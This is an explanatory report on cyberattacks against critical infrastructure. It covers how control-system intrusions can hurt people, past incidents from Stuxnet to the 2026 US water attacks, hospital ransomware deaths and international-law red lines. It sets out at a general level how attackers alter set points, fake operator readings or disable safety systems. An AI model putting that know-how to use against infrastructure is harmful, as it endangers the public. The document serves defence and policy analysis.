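# Cyber defence of critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks that could kill people

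## How an intrusion into a control system can injure people

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water supply and hospitals. Computers control much of the machinery behind these services, so someone who breaks into the computers can in principle hurt people who depend on the machinery or work beside it. Cyberattacks have rarely killed people because few groups had the necessary skills, and the states that had them mostly treated killing civilians this way as off limits. AI systems can now do some of the skilled work, which may weaken both reasons. This raises the questions of who could now attempt a lethal attack and which defences would still stop one.

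So far AI seems to have reduced the effort an attack takes more than it has changed the method. The security specialists interviewed for Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) thought that attackers still break in much as they did before, but need less time and expertise to understand specialised equipment. Attackers used to have to obtain the devices or study technical manuals closely to learn how they worked. Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a security company found three of ten AI models could plan complete attacks on industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Planning an attack is still far from injuring someone, and most of the remaining steps involve machinery.

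### Office computers and plant computers

Governments define critical infrastructure broadly. The definition in a 2001 US law, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers physical or virtual systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. US officials sort these into sixteen sectors, including dams, chemical plants, food, finance and emergency services. Private companies own and run many of these systems and assets.

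These sectors use two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and patient records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard US government reference on the subject, compares the two. In an office, the main worry is data theft or corruption, and staff can usually tolerate a short outage or restart a faulty machine. In a plant, human safety comes first and the physical process second, and even a momentary stoppage may be unacceptable.

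Office and plant computers used to be largely separate. Plant computers ran on specialised hardware, used their makers' own protocols and had no link to the outside. Over time, operators gave them ordinary operating systems and network connections because managers wanted production data and engineers wanted to work on equipment remotely. These connections also give an intruder in the office network a possible path to plant equipment such as pumps.

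### From a sensor to the operator's screen

A pump that fills a town's water tower can be controlled automatically. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares each reading with two levels chosen by engineers, called set points. It starts the pump when the water falls to the lower set point and stops it when the water reaches the upper one. Engineers call this arrangement a control loop, and it can run for months without anyone touching it.

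A utility may have dozens of such sites spread over many miles, so its operators monitor and control them remotely with software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A server in the control centre collects readings from each site every few seconds or every minute, stores them, and displays them on a screen. If a value leaves its permitted range, the software raises an alarm. An operator can use the same screen to start the pump manually or send the PLC a new set point.

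The operator knows the state of the water in the tower only from a reading that passes through a sensor, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a network and a server. Anyone who can alter the reading at any of those points can mislead the operator about the water.

Suppose the same pump feeds a reactor in a chemical plant, where too much liquid could burst the vessel. Such a plant would normally add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system used only to bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. This system has its own sensors, logic and valve or switch. It does nothing until the process passes the limit, and then it stops the pump, whatever the PLC is doing. Stouffer and colleagues describe these systems as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites.

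A safety system's value depends on its being separate from the ordinary controls. Designers traditionally kept the two physically apart so that a failure in one could not spread to the other. Some newer products let them communicate, or combine them in one device, which gives operators better information about the safety system. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Assante and Lee (2015) objected that putting safety systems on the same network as operations greatly reduces the work an attacker has to do. It also gives defenders fewer chances to catch intruders before they reach the safety system.

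### Losing sight and losing command

Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the true state of a process, and loss of control means that they can no longer command it. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, uses both terms only for lasting conditions and calls the temporary versions denial of view and denial of control. A loss of view requires someone to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. In a loss of control, operators still cannot issue commands after the interference has ended.

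Either condition can hurt people only if something else goes wrong while nobody can see or correct it. If the screens in the control centre go blank, for example, the PLC at the tower can keep filling and stopping as before.

A screen that shows false normal readings is worse than a blank one, because it gives operators no reason to suspect a problem and send someone to the site. MITRE lists this separately, as "manipulation of view". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US federal advisory of July 2026 described intruders who did something similar by altering the logic in PLCs so that systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting the operators.

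### Two routes to harm

An intruder can injure people directly by manipulating the physical process that the system controls. They could use a pump or valve to raise the pressure in a pipe or vessel beyond what the metal can withstand, make a treatment works add too much of a chemical or too little disinfectant to drinking water, or set machinery moving while a worker is inside it. This can endanger staff on site, neighbours if something toxic or flammable escapes, and anyone who drinks the affected water.

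Disabling a safety instrumented system also belongs to this route, but the harm comes later. The plant runs normally until an ordinary fault or a second malicious change pushes the process past its safe limit and nothing stops it.

An intrusion can also injure people indirectly, by stopping a service they depend on. Homes go without heat in winter. A hospital that has lost its computers turns ambulances away, so patients take longer to reach care. A laboratory cannot return blood tests, so doctors have to wait or treat patients without the results. Attackers have already come close to cutting off heat to homes in Poland. *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by the national computer emergency team CERT Polska, describes an attack that shut down a steam turbine at a plant heating about 50,000 residents. The operators' prompt response limited the effect.

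This second route is much easier for the attacker. Someone who knows nothing about pumps or valves can make the hospital and the laboratory fail by damaging office IT alone, and may want only a ransom. Failures also spread from one service to another. In a case described by Stouffer and colleagues, a fault in the radio links of a power company's SCADA system leaves operators unable to monitor or control the network. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout over a wide area, which can then stop water treatment and pipelines that rely on the grid. But the attacker has little control over how many people suffer, which depends on the weather, how long the outage lasts and who has a backup generator.

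An attack on a safety system can injure people by either route. Assante and Lee list both disabling a safety system and setting one off among an attacker's possible aims. A power station that trips to its safe state protects its own workers and equipment, but its customers lose their electricity, which is sometimes dangerous.

### What has to go wrong, in order

For someone to be hurt by the direct route, five things have to happen.

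1. **Access.** The attacker gets into some computer that belongs to the operator or to one of its suppliers.
2. **Reach into OT.** From there the attacker finds a way to the machines that control equipment.
3. **A harmful change.** The attacker makes the equipment do something dangerous, which is different from merely making it stop.
4. **Failure of the protections.** Relief valves, mechanical limits and safety systems do not contain the change.
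5. **Failure of people to notice in time.** Nobody sees the problem and steps in before the damage is done.

Assante and Lee divide an attack on a control system into two stages. Stage one resembles ordinary espionage: the attacker studies the organisation, gets in, sets up a hidden channel and looks around. Much of the information an attacker needs about a plant, including engineering documents and details of the process, is on the office network, so a long stay there can prepare for stage two. In stage two, the attacker builds an attack for that particular plant, tests it on similar equipment, and only then uses it. Months can pass between the stages. If an operator connects a controller directly to the internet, the attacker can skip stage one.

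Attackers have usually lacked either the ability or the wish to carry out stage two. Two plants that make the same product may have different pipes, controllers and limits. To cause a chosen physical effect, an attacker has to understand the process about as well as the engineers who designed it, and get round the safeguards they built in against accidents. Stopping a control system is much easier than making it do something specific, and Assante and Lee rank it as easier. Their judgement dates from 2015, and the difficulty of making a system do something specific is the barrier that AI help with manuals and unfamiliar equipment would lower first.

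Many intruders also have little reason to cause physical damage. A spy service often gains more from staying hidden in a network than from breaking anything, and criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. Intruders can still cause damage by accident, because old industrial equipment is delicate. A simple scan to identify the machines on a plant network can interrupt communications that the process needs. Assante and Lee point out that if a state caused such an accident, the other side might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

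Even after an attacker makes a harmful change, staff may have time to respond before anyone is hurt. A water tower that holds two days' supply gives them two days to notice that the pump has stopped. Pressure in a sealed vessel can pass its limit far faster than a person can react, so plants with fast processes rely on automatic protection. In Braham, Minnesota, staff took 90 minutes to restore a well that malfunctioned during a wave of attacks in July 2026, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. TechInformed reported that the effect at each site in that wave depended partly on what the controller operated and on whether staff could switch to manual controls. Some places had low pressure, flooding or notices to boil water, but officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of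 AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

Few attempts end in injury because an attacker must get past all five conditions, but the conditions protect people much less when a single act can remove two of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in 100,000 then injures somebody. But if the change that makes the process dangerous also puts normal readings on the operators' screens, and the safety system shares a network with the controller and goes down with it, the last two conditions give no extra protection and the figure rises to one in 1,000.

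Those odds cannot be calculated from real incidents, because nobody records all the attempts. Waterfall Security, which sells protection for industrial networks, lists 57 publicly known breaches with physical consequences in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024 (*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, 2026). The company uses "physical consequences" broadly. The cases it highlights include a long production shutdown at a car maker and weeks of cancelled and delayed flights, which were expensive but unlikely to injure anyone.

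### Why old equipment stays open to attack

Offices replace their computers every three to five years, but Stouffer and colleagues estimate that plant equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. A controller installed before anyone thought of connecting it to the internet may therefore still be running a pump.

When a maker finds a security flaw in office software, it releases a fix, called a patch, which most machines install automatically. In a plant, the maker and the operator both have to test the patch first, because a mistake could disrupt the process. Installing it may require stopping equipment that runs day and night, which operators have to plan days or weeks ahead. Some systems then need another check that they still meet their requirements. Others run on operating systems so old that the maker no longer issues patches.

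Adding protection from outside is also difficult. Many controllers have only enough memory and computing power for their task, which leaves none for security software. The operator may depend on a single supplier for support and may lose that support by installing another company's product. Some sites are so remote that they are hard to visit. Even a fully patched controller may have no password protection or encryption, because its designers never included any. An attacker who can reach such a controller doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because it carries out commands from any sender.

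Assante and Lee nevertheless argued that industrial networks are easier to defend than office networks, because the machines on them do much the same thing every day, the layout seldom changes, and an intruder has to cross several layers before reaching physical equipment. Their argument applies to networks that are carefully designed and kept off the internet, but the July attackers at the water utilities got in through internet-connected devices.

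## What attacks on infrastructure have done to people so far

There is no confirmed case of a hacker killing someone by making industrial machinery dangerous. Several attacks have broken equipment or cut off heat, water or electricity, apparently without killing anyone. The deaths that officials and researchers have linked to cyberattacks were those of hospital patients, after criminals locked computers and demanded money.

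Some accounts of these attacks rest on indictments or official investigations, others on a security company's analysis, and the British case below rests partly on a newspaper's unnamed sources. "None reported" in the table means only that nobody has publicly described an injury.

| Attack | Damage to equipment | Service lost | Injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges (estimate) | None to the public | None reported |
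| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Some communication devices | Power to about 225,000 customers, up to six hours | None reported |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | None reported | About a fifth of the city's power, about an hour | None reported |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | None reported | Two plant shutdowns | None reported |
| Düsseldorf hospital, 2020 | Office IT only | Emergency care, 13 days | One death, which prosecutors found the attack did not cause |
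| Lviv heating, 2024 | None reported | Heat to over 600 buildings, about two days | None reported |
| London blood tests, 2024 | Office and laboratory IT | Most testing, for months | One death to which a delayed result contributed |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Controllers at wind and solar farms | Limited | None reported |
| US water systems, 2026 | Controllers locked or altered | Low pressure, flooding, short outages | None reported |
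| British power plant, 2026 | Not public | One small plant, four days | None reported |

### Attacks on machinery

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is still the clearest case of software breaking machines. It reached the controllers at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, until some failed, while the operators' screens showed normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together, though neither government has officially admitted it.

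Ukraine suffered the first publicly confirmed blackout from a cyberattack on 23 December 2015. Intruders at three regional electricity companies used the companies' own control software to disconnect substations. They also wrecked communication devices so that the control rooms could not reconnect the substations remotely. They flooded a call centre with bogus calls so that customers could not report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and reconnected them by hand, which took up to six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for weeks.

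The second Ukrainian blackout, on 17 December 2016, affected a single transmission substation near Kyiv and lasted about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, re-examined the malware in 2019 and concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect power lines, so that crews hurrying to restore supply would damage the equipment themselves. Mistakes in the code stopped that part from working. Slowik inferred the intention from the code, and nobody on the attackers' side has confirmed it. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over both blackouts, but none has stood trial.

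The attack that came closest to injuring people directly took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Intruders installed malware that researchers named Triton in the plant's safety instrumented system. The plant shut down automatically twice that summer. Staff took the first shutdown for an ordinary fault and restarted the plant, and investigators found the malware only after the second.

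FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage and had tripped the safety system by accident. If so, their error put the plant into its safe state and protected the workers. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the United States charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors said the malware would have let its users damage the plant and injure people nearby. It is still not known what the attackers meant to do once they controlled the safety system.

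An attack on an Iranian steelworks in June 2022 may have come close to injuring workers. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published security-camera footage that appears to show workers leaving an area shortly before machinery spills molten steel and a fire starts. The group claimed it took care to protect bystanders. The company said it had foiled the attack and suffered no structural damage, which seems inconsistent with the footage.

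In January 2024, a cyberattack on the district heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, made its controllers report false measurements. The system then sent cold water to more than 600 apartment blocks while the temperature outside was below freezing, and the company needed almost two days to fix the problem. Dragos described the attack six months later, partly from information supplied by Ukrainian security officials, and did not say who was responsible. There seems to be no published count of residents who fell ill, but people may have been harmed, since two days without heat in January is dangerous for frail people living alone.

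### The Oldsmar alarm

People often cite a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, as proof that hackers have tried to poison a town. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that someone had taken over an operator's screen and raised the setting for lye to more than a hundred times its normal level. Lye is a caustic chemical used in small amounts to treat water. The operator saw the change and reversed it at once. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that other checks would probably have caught the problem first.

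Two years later, Al Braithwaite, who was city manager when it happened, called the episode a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. A hacker may still have been responsible, but there is no longer good evidence for that.

There is better evidence for a similar attempt in Israel. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists an April 2020 attempt to poison the Israeli water supply by raising its chlorine level as one of a long series of Iranian operations against water systems. Israeli officials said at the time that they had stopped it before it did any harm.

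### Hospitals and the problem of proof

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. On 10 September 2020, it disabled computer systems at University Hospital Düsseldorf in Germany, and the hospital had to stop taking emergency patients. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta was sent to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment began roughly an hour late, and she died. The criminals had apparently meant to attack the university that the hospital belongs to. When police told them they had hit a hospital, they handed over the key to unlock the files and did not demand payment, but the emergency department stayed closed for 13 days.

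News reports around the world called this the first death from a cyberattack. Prosecutors in Cologne considered a charge of negligent homicide, which required them to show that the delay had affected the outcome. After two months of inquiries and several medical opinions, they concluded that the woman was so ill that she would probably have died even if the nearer hospital had admitted her. They dropped the homicide inquiry but kept looking for the attackers for hacking and extortion.

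The London case is stronger. On 3 June 2024 Qilin, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals and for family doctors in south-east London. Laboratories could no longer send results electronically, so staff printed them and carried them to the wards. Hospitals could not match blood for transfusions as quickly as usual, so they appealed for donors with type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. It took months to restore full service.

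A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The investigators were looking for lessons and did not have to decide whether the patient would have lived with a prompt result, the question that ended the homicide inquiry in Düsseldorf. The trust named the attack as a contributor even though it had reason to avoid embarrassment. No other publicly known death has an official finding that links it as strongly to a cyberattack.

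Teiranni Kidd gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama in July 2019, during a ransomware attack on the hospital. Her daughter had severe brain damage and died nine months later. Kidd's lawsuit said the attack had cut off the display that normally showed the baby's heart rate to staff at the nurses' station. In messages that became part of the case, the doctor who delivered the baby wrote that she would have performed a caesarean had she seen the readings. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The link between attack and injury is easier to follow than in the Düsseldorf case, because the missing display can be tied to a specific medical decision, but it remained an allegation.

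### Deaths that appear only in statistics

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), University of Minnesota health researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay assembled a list of ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared what changed at hospitals after an attack with what changed over the same weeks at hospitals that were not attacked. They did not try to determine why any particular patient had died.

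The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. That fall makes the attack's effect on deaths hard to measure. Once a hospital starts turning ambulances away, the patients who still arrive may be healthier or sicker than usual, and a change in their death rate could reflect that difference. So the researchers concentrated on patients who were already admitted when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was in that group.

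About three in every 100 such patients died in hospital in normal times, compared with about four in every 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated 42 to 67 additional deaths among Medicare patients over the whole period.

These figures also explain why prosecutors and coroners find so little. Suppose the estimate is exactly right, and 100 patients are in an attacked hospital. Four die, and three of them would have died anyway. For each of the four, the odds are three to one that the attack made no difference. A medical expert asked about each patient separately might clear the attackers in all four deaths, even though they caused one of them. Only unusual evidence about a particular patient, such as a missing heart-rate display, could change those odds.

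The estimate could be too high or too low. It depends on the assumption that attacked hospitals would otherwise have fared much like the others, and the deaths are few enough that chance could have affected the result. Other limitations make it likely to be too low. The claims data leave out younger patients and the many older Americans in privately run Medicare plans. The main result covers only deaths inside the attacked hospital, so it misses people who died after going home, died during a longer ambulance journey, or never came, as well as patients who died at neighbouring hospitals that had to take the overflow.

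There is some evidence that overflow from an attacked hospital affects care at nearby hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023), writing in *JAMA Network Open*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego after ransomware hit a different hospital group nearby. Compared with the weeks before, the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled during the attack, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The attacked hospitals would presumably have treated the additional stroke patients otherwise. The study did not measure deaths, but stroke patients lose brain tissue while they wait, and crowding makes waits longer.

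This research makes it very likely that ransomware has killed patients, probably dozens in the United States alone. The evidence for that total is much stronger than the evidence that ransomware killed any particular patient.

### Poland in 2025

Small waterworks in Poland were easy targets for intruders in 2025. Pro-Russian groups posted videos that appeared to show them changing settings at plants serving small towns, including Szczytno and Tolkmicko. The videos are propaganda and may be exaggerated, but Polish authorities treated the break-ins as real. There were no reports of illness.

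In August of that year Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, said that Poland had stopped an attack that could have left a large city without water. He said it was part of a wider Russian campaign of sabotage, but did not name the city or describe the method. Without those details, nobody outside the government can tell whether the attackers reached the pump controls or only an office network. Gawkowski also had little reason to play down the danger, because he was announcing a success.

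On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and hard frost, cyberattacks hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska published a long technical account a month later. The attackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms, and the grid companies lost remote contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers, and the heat stayed on. A turbine shutdown at a smaller heating plant had only a limited effect.

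Investigators attribute the attack to the Russian state but disagree about which part of it was involved. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure matched that of a group Western governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET, a Slovak security company, attributed the wiping program with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. The attackers chose the coldest part of the winter and made no visible effort to spare homes that depended on the heating.

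### The American water attacks of 2026

US agencies had warned about attacks on water systems months before the largest wave. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and other agencies announced that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting equipment at water and wastewater plants and had disrupted some of them (EPA, 2026). The agencies updated the warning on 22 July, four days before the attacks in Minnesota began.

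The attackers reached more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the city could then supply only the water already in its tower, and that it asked residents to use less for a few hours. Accounts of the repair differ slightly, though both may be true. The mayor's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes staff isolating the system and restoring a backup, while *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump.

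Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, lost communication with its water equipment until the following afternoon. Crews kept the system running, and the city reported no effect on water levels or quality. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a brief state of emergency. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed overnight, and officials told people to boil their water. McLaughlin also mentions outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

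According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached controllers that were open to the internet and locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities could no longer monitor their equipment, and others could no longer monitor or use it. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the control logic at several of its sites. This is more serious than a changed password, because operators can regain access to a controller without knowing that it now behaves differently.

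Counts of the victims grew through August, partly because investigators found more and partly because the counts covered different things. On 30 July the FBI knew of attacks in seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* raised the number to 12, citing unnamed sources, and Defense One (2026) gave the same figure. By the end of August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was reporting that more than 100 systems had been targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. A targeted system did not necessarily lose water. Minnesota's IT agency counted a community as affected if investigators found malicious activity in its equipment, whether or not its water supply was interrupted.

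Even so, Rob Lee, who was Assante's co-author on the 2015 paper about control-system attacks and now runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets having their operations affected at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

Who carried out the attacks is less certain than many headlines suggested. The FBI named nobody in its July notice, and Defense One reported in August that CISA had not publicly attributed the intrusions. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, thought researchers should treat the attacks as Iranian until proven otherwise. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that there was intelligence linking them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. CSIS cites Iran's long history of attacks on water systems and the choice of controllers as signs of Iranian involvement.

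The choice of controllers is weak evidence of who was responsible. Many of these devices were open to the internet and still had their factory passwords, which anyone can find or guess, so a criminal or a teenager could have broken in the same way. The timing during a war, the earlier official warnings and the reported intelligence are stronger evidence. Minnesota officials had not established that one culprit was behind every case in their state. Iran is the most likely culprit for the wave as a whole, but imitators may have carried out some of the attacks.

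No official reported any illness or injury. ASIS International says utility staff prevented serious risks to public health by quickly isolating affected systems. But the FBI and EPA described how people could have become ill. When pressure falls in a water main, untreated groundwater can seep in through leaks, which is why officials tell people to boil water after a loss of pressure. Any illness would appear days later as stomach trouble in scattered households, and most people affected would never see a doctor, so a few dozen extra cases in a county could easily go unnoticed.

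### A British power plant, and the reports of December

At about the same time as the American attacks, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The public learned of it only on 22 August, from the Telegraph, which blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian government. The British government confirmed that an incident had affected a small generator and said that the wider energy system had never been at risk, but it did not blame Iran or anyone else and would not identify the site (Stan, 2026: *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*).

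Other newspapers described the site as a peaker plant, one of dozens in Britain that burn gas for short periods when demand is high. Many of them run for only a few hours a week, so the grid can easily absorb the loss of one in July. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, found no noticeable effect on supply. Officials have not explained how the attackers got in or how staff restored the plant. The four-day outage could mean that the attackers did real damage or that a cautious operator checked the plant thoroughly before restarting it.

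Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. He said nobody had revealed which devices the hackers reached in Britain. Without that information, the argument for a single group rests mostly on the timing of the attacks.

On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). It attributes a campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers, a group that drew attention in 2023 by putting anti-Israel messages on equipment at a waterworks in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) treats the activity as a new campaign by the hackers behind the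 earlier attacks on American water utilities.

Unit 42 thinks the main change is that the group has moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls, including alarms. If that is right, attacks that used to embarrass victims now remove some of what protects people. Unit 42 is part of a company that sells protection against such attacks, although it did the research with Siemens, which makes industrial controllers. The term "safety controls" is also loose. An alarm on an ordinary controller provides less protection than the separate safety system that the Triton attackers reached in Saudi Arabia, though silencing it could still leave a town unaware that its pumps had stopped. As of early December, there was no public report that the campaign had injured anyone.

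### Why the count is probably too low

Deaths connected with cyberattacks are found in hospitals partly because people look for them there. A hospital records when a patient died and what treatment came first, and it often investigates unexpected deaths. Heating companies and waterworks have no such records about their customers. If an elderly man died of a heart attack in a cold flat in Lviv, his death certificate would give the heart attack as the cause, and nobody at the heating company would hear of his death.

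Ordinary power cuts suggest how many deaths from an outage can go unrecognised. In August 2003 an accidental fault blacked out much of the north-eastern United States, leaving New York City without power for about a day. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that about 90 more people died in the city during the blackout than would be expected at that time of year, many of them from causes such as heart and lung disease that no one would have blamed on the power cut. The Ukrainian blackouts were much shorter and affected fewer people, so they would have caused far fewer deaths, perhaps none. No comparable study of them, or of the outage in Lviv, appears to exist.

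Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which handles serious attacks, does not routinely acknowledge individual incidents. The public learned of the power plant incident a month late, from a newspaper, and of the death in London after a year. Companies also have reason to keep quiet, because disclosure can bring lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. The people making repairs can also mistake an attack for a breakdown, as they did with the first shutdown at the Saudi plant.

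Some incidents have also been overstated. Oldsmar and Düsseldorf were both treated as milestones until investigators looked more closely and found them far less significant. But such corrections affect only a handful of famous cases, whereas the gaps in the records affect every outage that nobody studied. The true number of deaths is therefore probably higher than the public record shows, and most of the missing deaths are probably among hospital patients and people who were already frail.

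Cyberattacks on infrastructure may well have killed no one directly, since an explosion or a mass poisoning is hard to hide. The absence of known direct deaths is weaker evidence that plants are safe. The intruders in Saudi Arabia had already reached the system meant to prevent an explosion, and the plant's workers were lucky that the intruders made a mistake.

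## Why attacks that kill were treated as a red line

The workers at the Saudi plant survived by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for why no state is known to have used a cyberattack to kill large numbers of civilians. Officials usually attribute this to a red line, meaning an act that a state says would bring a severe response, or that others believe would bring one.

People have used "red line" to mean treaty law, a voluntary UN norm, a warning from a president or an alliance, or a habit of restraint that outsiders infer from the absence of deadly attacks. Some of these lines forbid much more than killing. The best-known American one, which President Biden drew in 2021, was a list of industries that were off limits to attack.

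### Force and self-defence in the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. The Charter's drafters had armies and bombers in mind in 1945, so lawyers now ask whether a cyberattack has the kind of effect a weapon would have.

Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, set out the American position in a speech to military lawyers, *International Law in Cyberspace* (Koh, 2012). He said that cyber activities that "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction" would probably count as a use of force. His examples were causing a nuclear plant to melt down, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. He argued that if breaking the dam with a bomb would be a use of force, opening it with code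 would be too.

Death and injury are the clearest test because they can be compared directly with the effects of a conventional attack. Lawyers can argue for years about whether wiping a bank's records resembles a bombing, since no bomb does only that, and Koh listed such effects among the questions he could not settle. An attack that floods a town and drowns people raises no such dispute, and it is also very hard for a government to ignore.

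The word "proximately" leaves room for dispute because it requires a close link between the attack and the death. The link is clear if an attack opens a dam, but much less so if it delays a blood test. Koh also wanted governments to consider the context, the target, the intent and who was responsible. One national position in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, includes indirect consequences if the attacker intended them or could reasonably have expected them. On that reading, a state that cut off a city's heating in January could be blamed for the resulting deaths from cold.

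Governments also disagree about whether every use of force is an "armed attack", the term in Article 51. The International Court of Justice decided in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. The United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. It might consider a cyberattack that killed one pump operator enough to justify a forcible response, while the court might not. In either case, the response must be necessary and proportionate. Koh added that it does not have to be another cyberattack.

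A state is responsible for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control, so it cannot avoid responsibility by hiring hackers. That control can be hard to prove. Attribution means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act, and Koh thought the difficulties were at least as much technical and political as legal.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

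The Charter deals with the gravest cases. Governments have also agreed on a much broader rule, but it is voluntary. The UN GGE (2015), a group of government experts on information security, recommended that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity or otherwise impair its operation. The General Assembly then called on member states to be guided by the group's report. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the talks that produced the report as the most influential negotiations so far on how states should behave online.

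The norm covers far more than killing, and a state would breach it by blacking out a city for an hour even if nobody was hurt. But the full wording, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), applies to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government could argue that a particular operation violated no obligation and fell outside the norm. The text also concerns damage and impairment, which leaves it unclear whether a state may keep hidden access to another country's power grid without yet disrupting it.

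Breaching this norm carries no penalty. A draft report from the UN OEWG (2021), a later working group open to all members, calls it and the ten accompanying norms "voluntary, non-binding". The norms also apply mainly in peacetime. In a war, a power station that supplies an army may be a lawful target.

Diplomats continue to discuss the norms in a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism. Its first substantive session ran from 20 to 24 July 2026 (EU, 2026). The attacks on Minnesota's water systems began two days after that session ended.

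### What counts as an attack in wartime

During an armed conflict, international humanitarian law limits how the parties may fight and gives "attack" a technical meaning. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Anyone planning an attack must aim only at military objectives, take precautions to spare civilians, and call it off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If an operation falls short of an attack, commanders must still direct it at a military objective and take constant care to spare civilians, but they don't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the same way.

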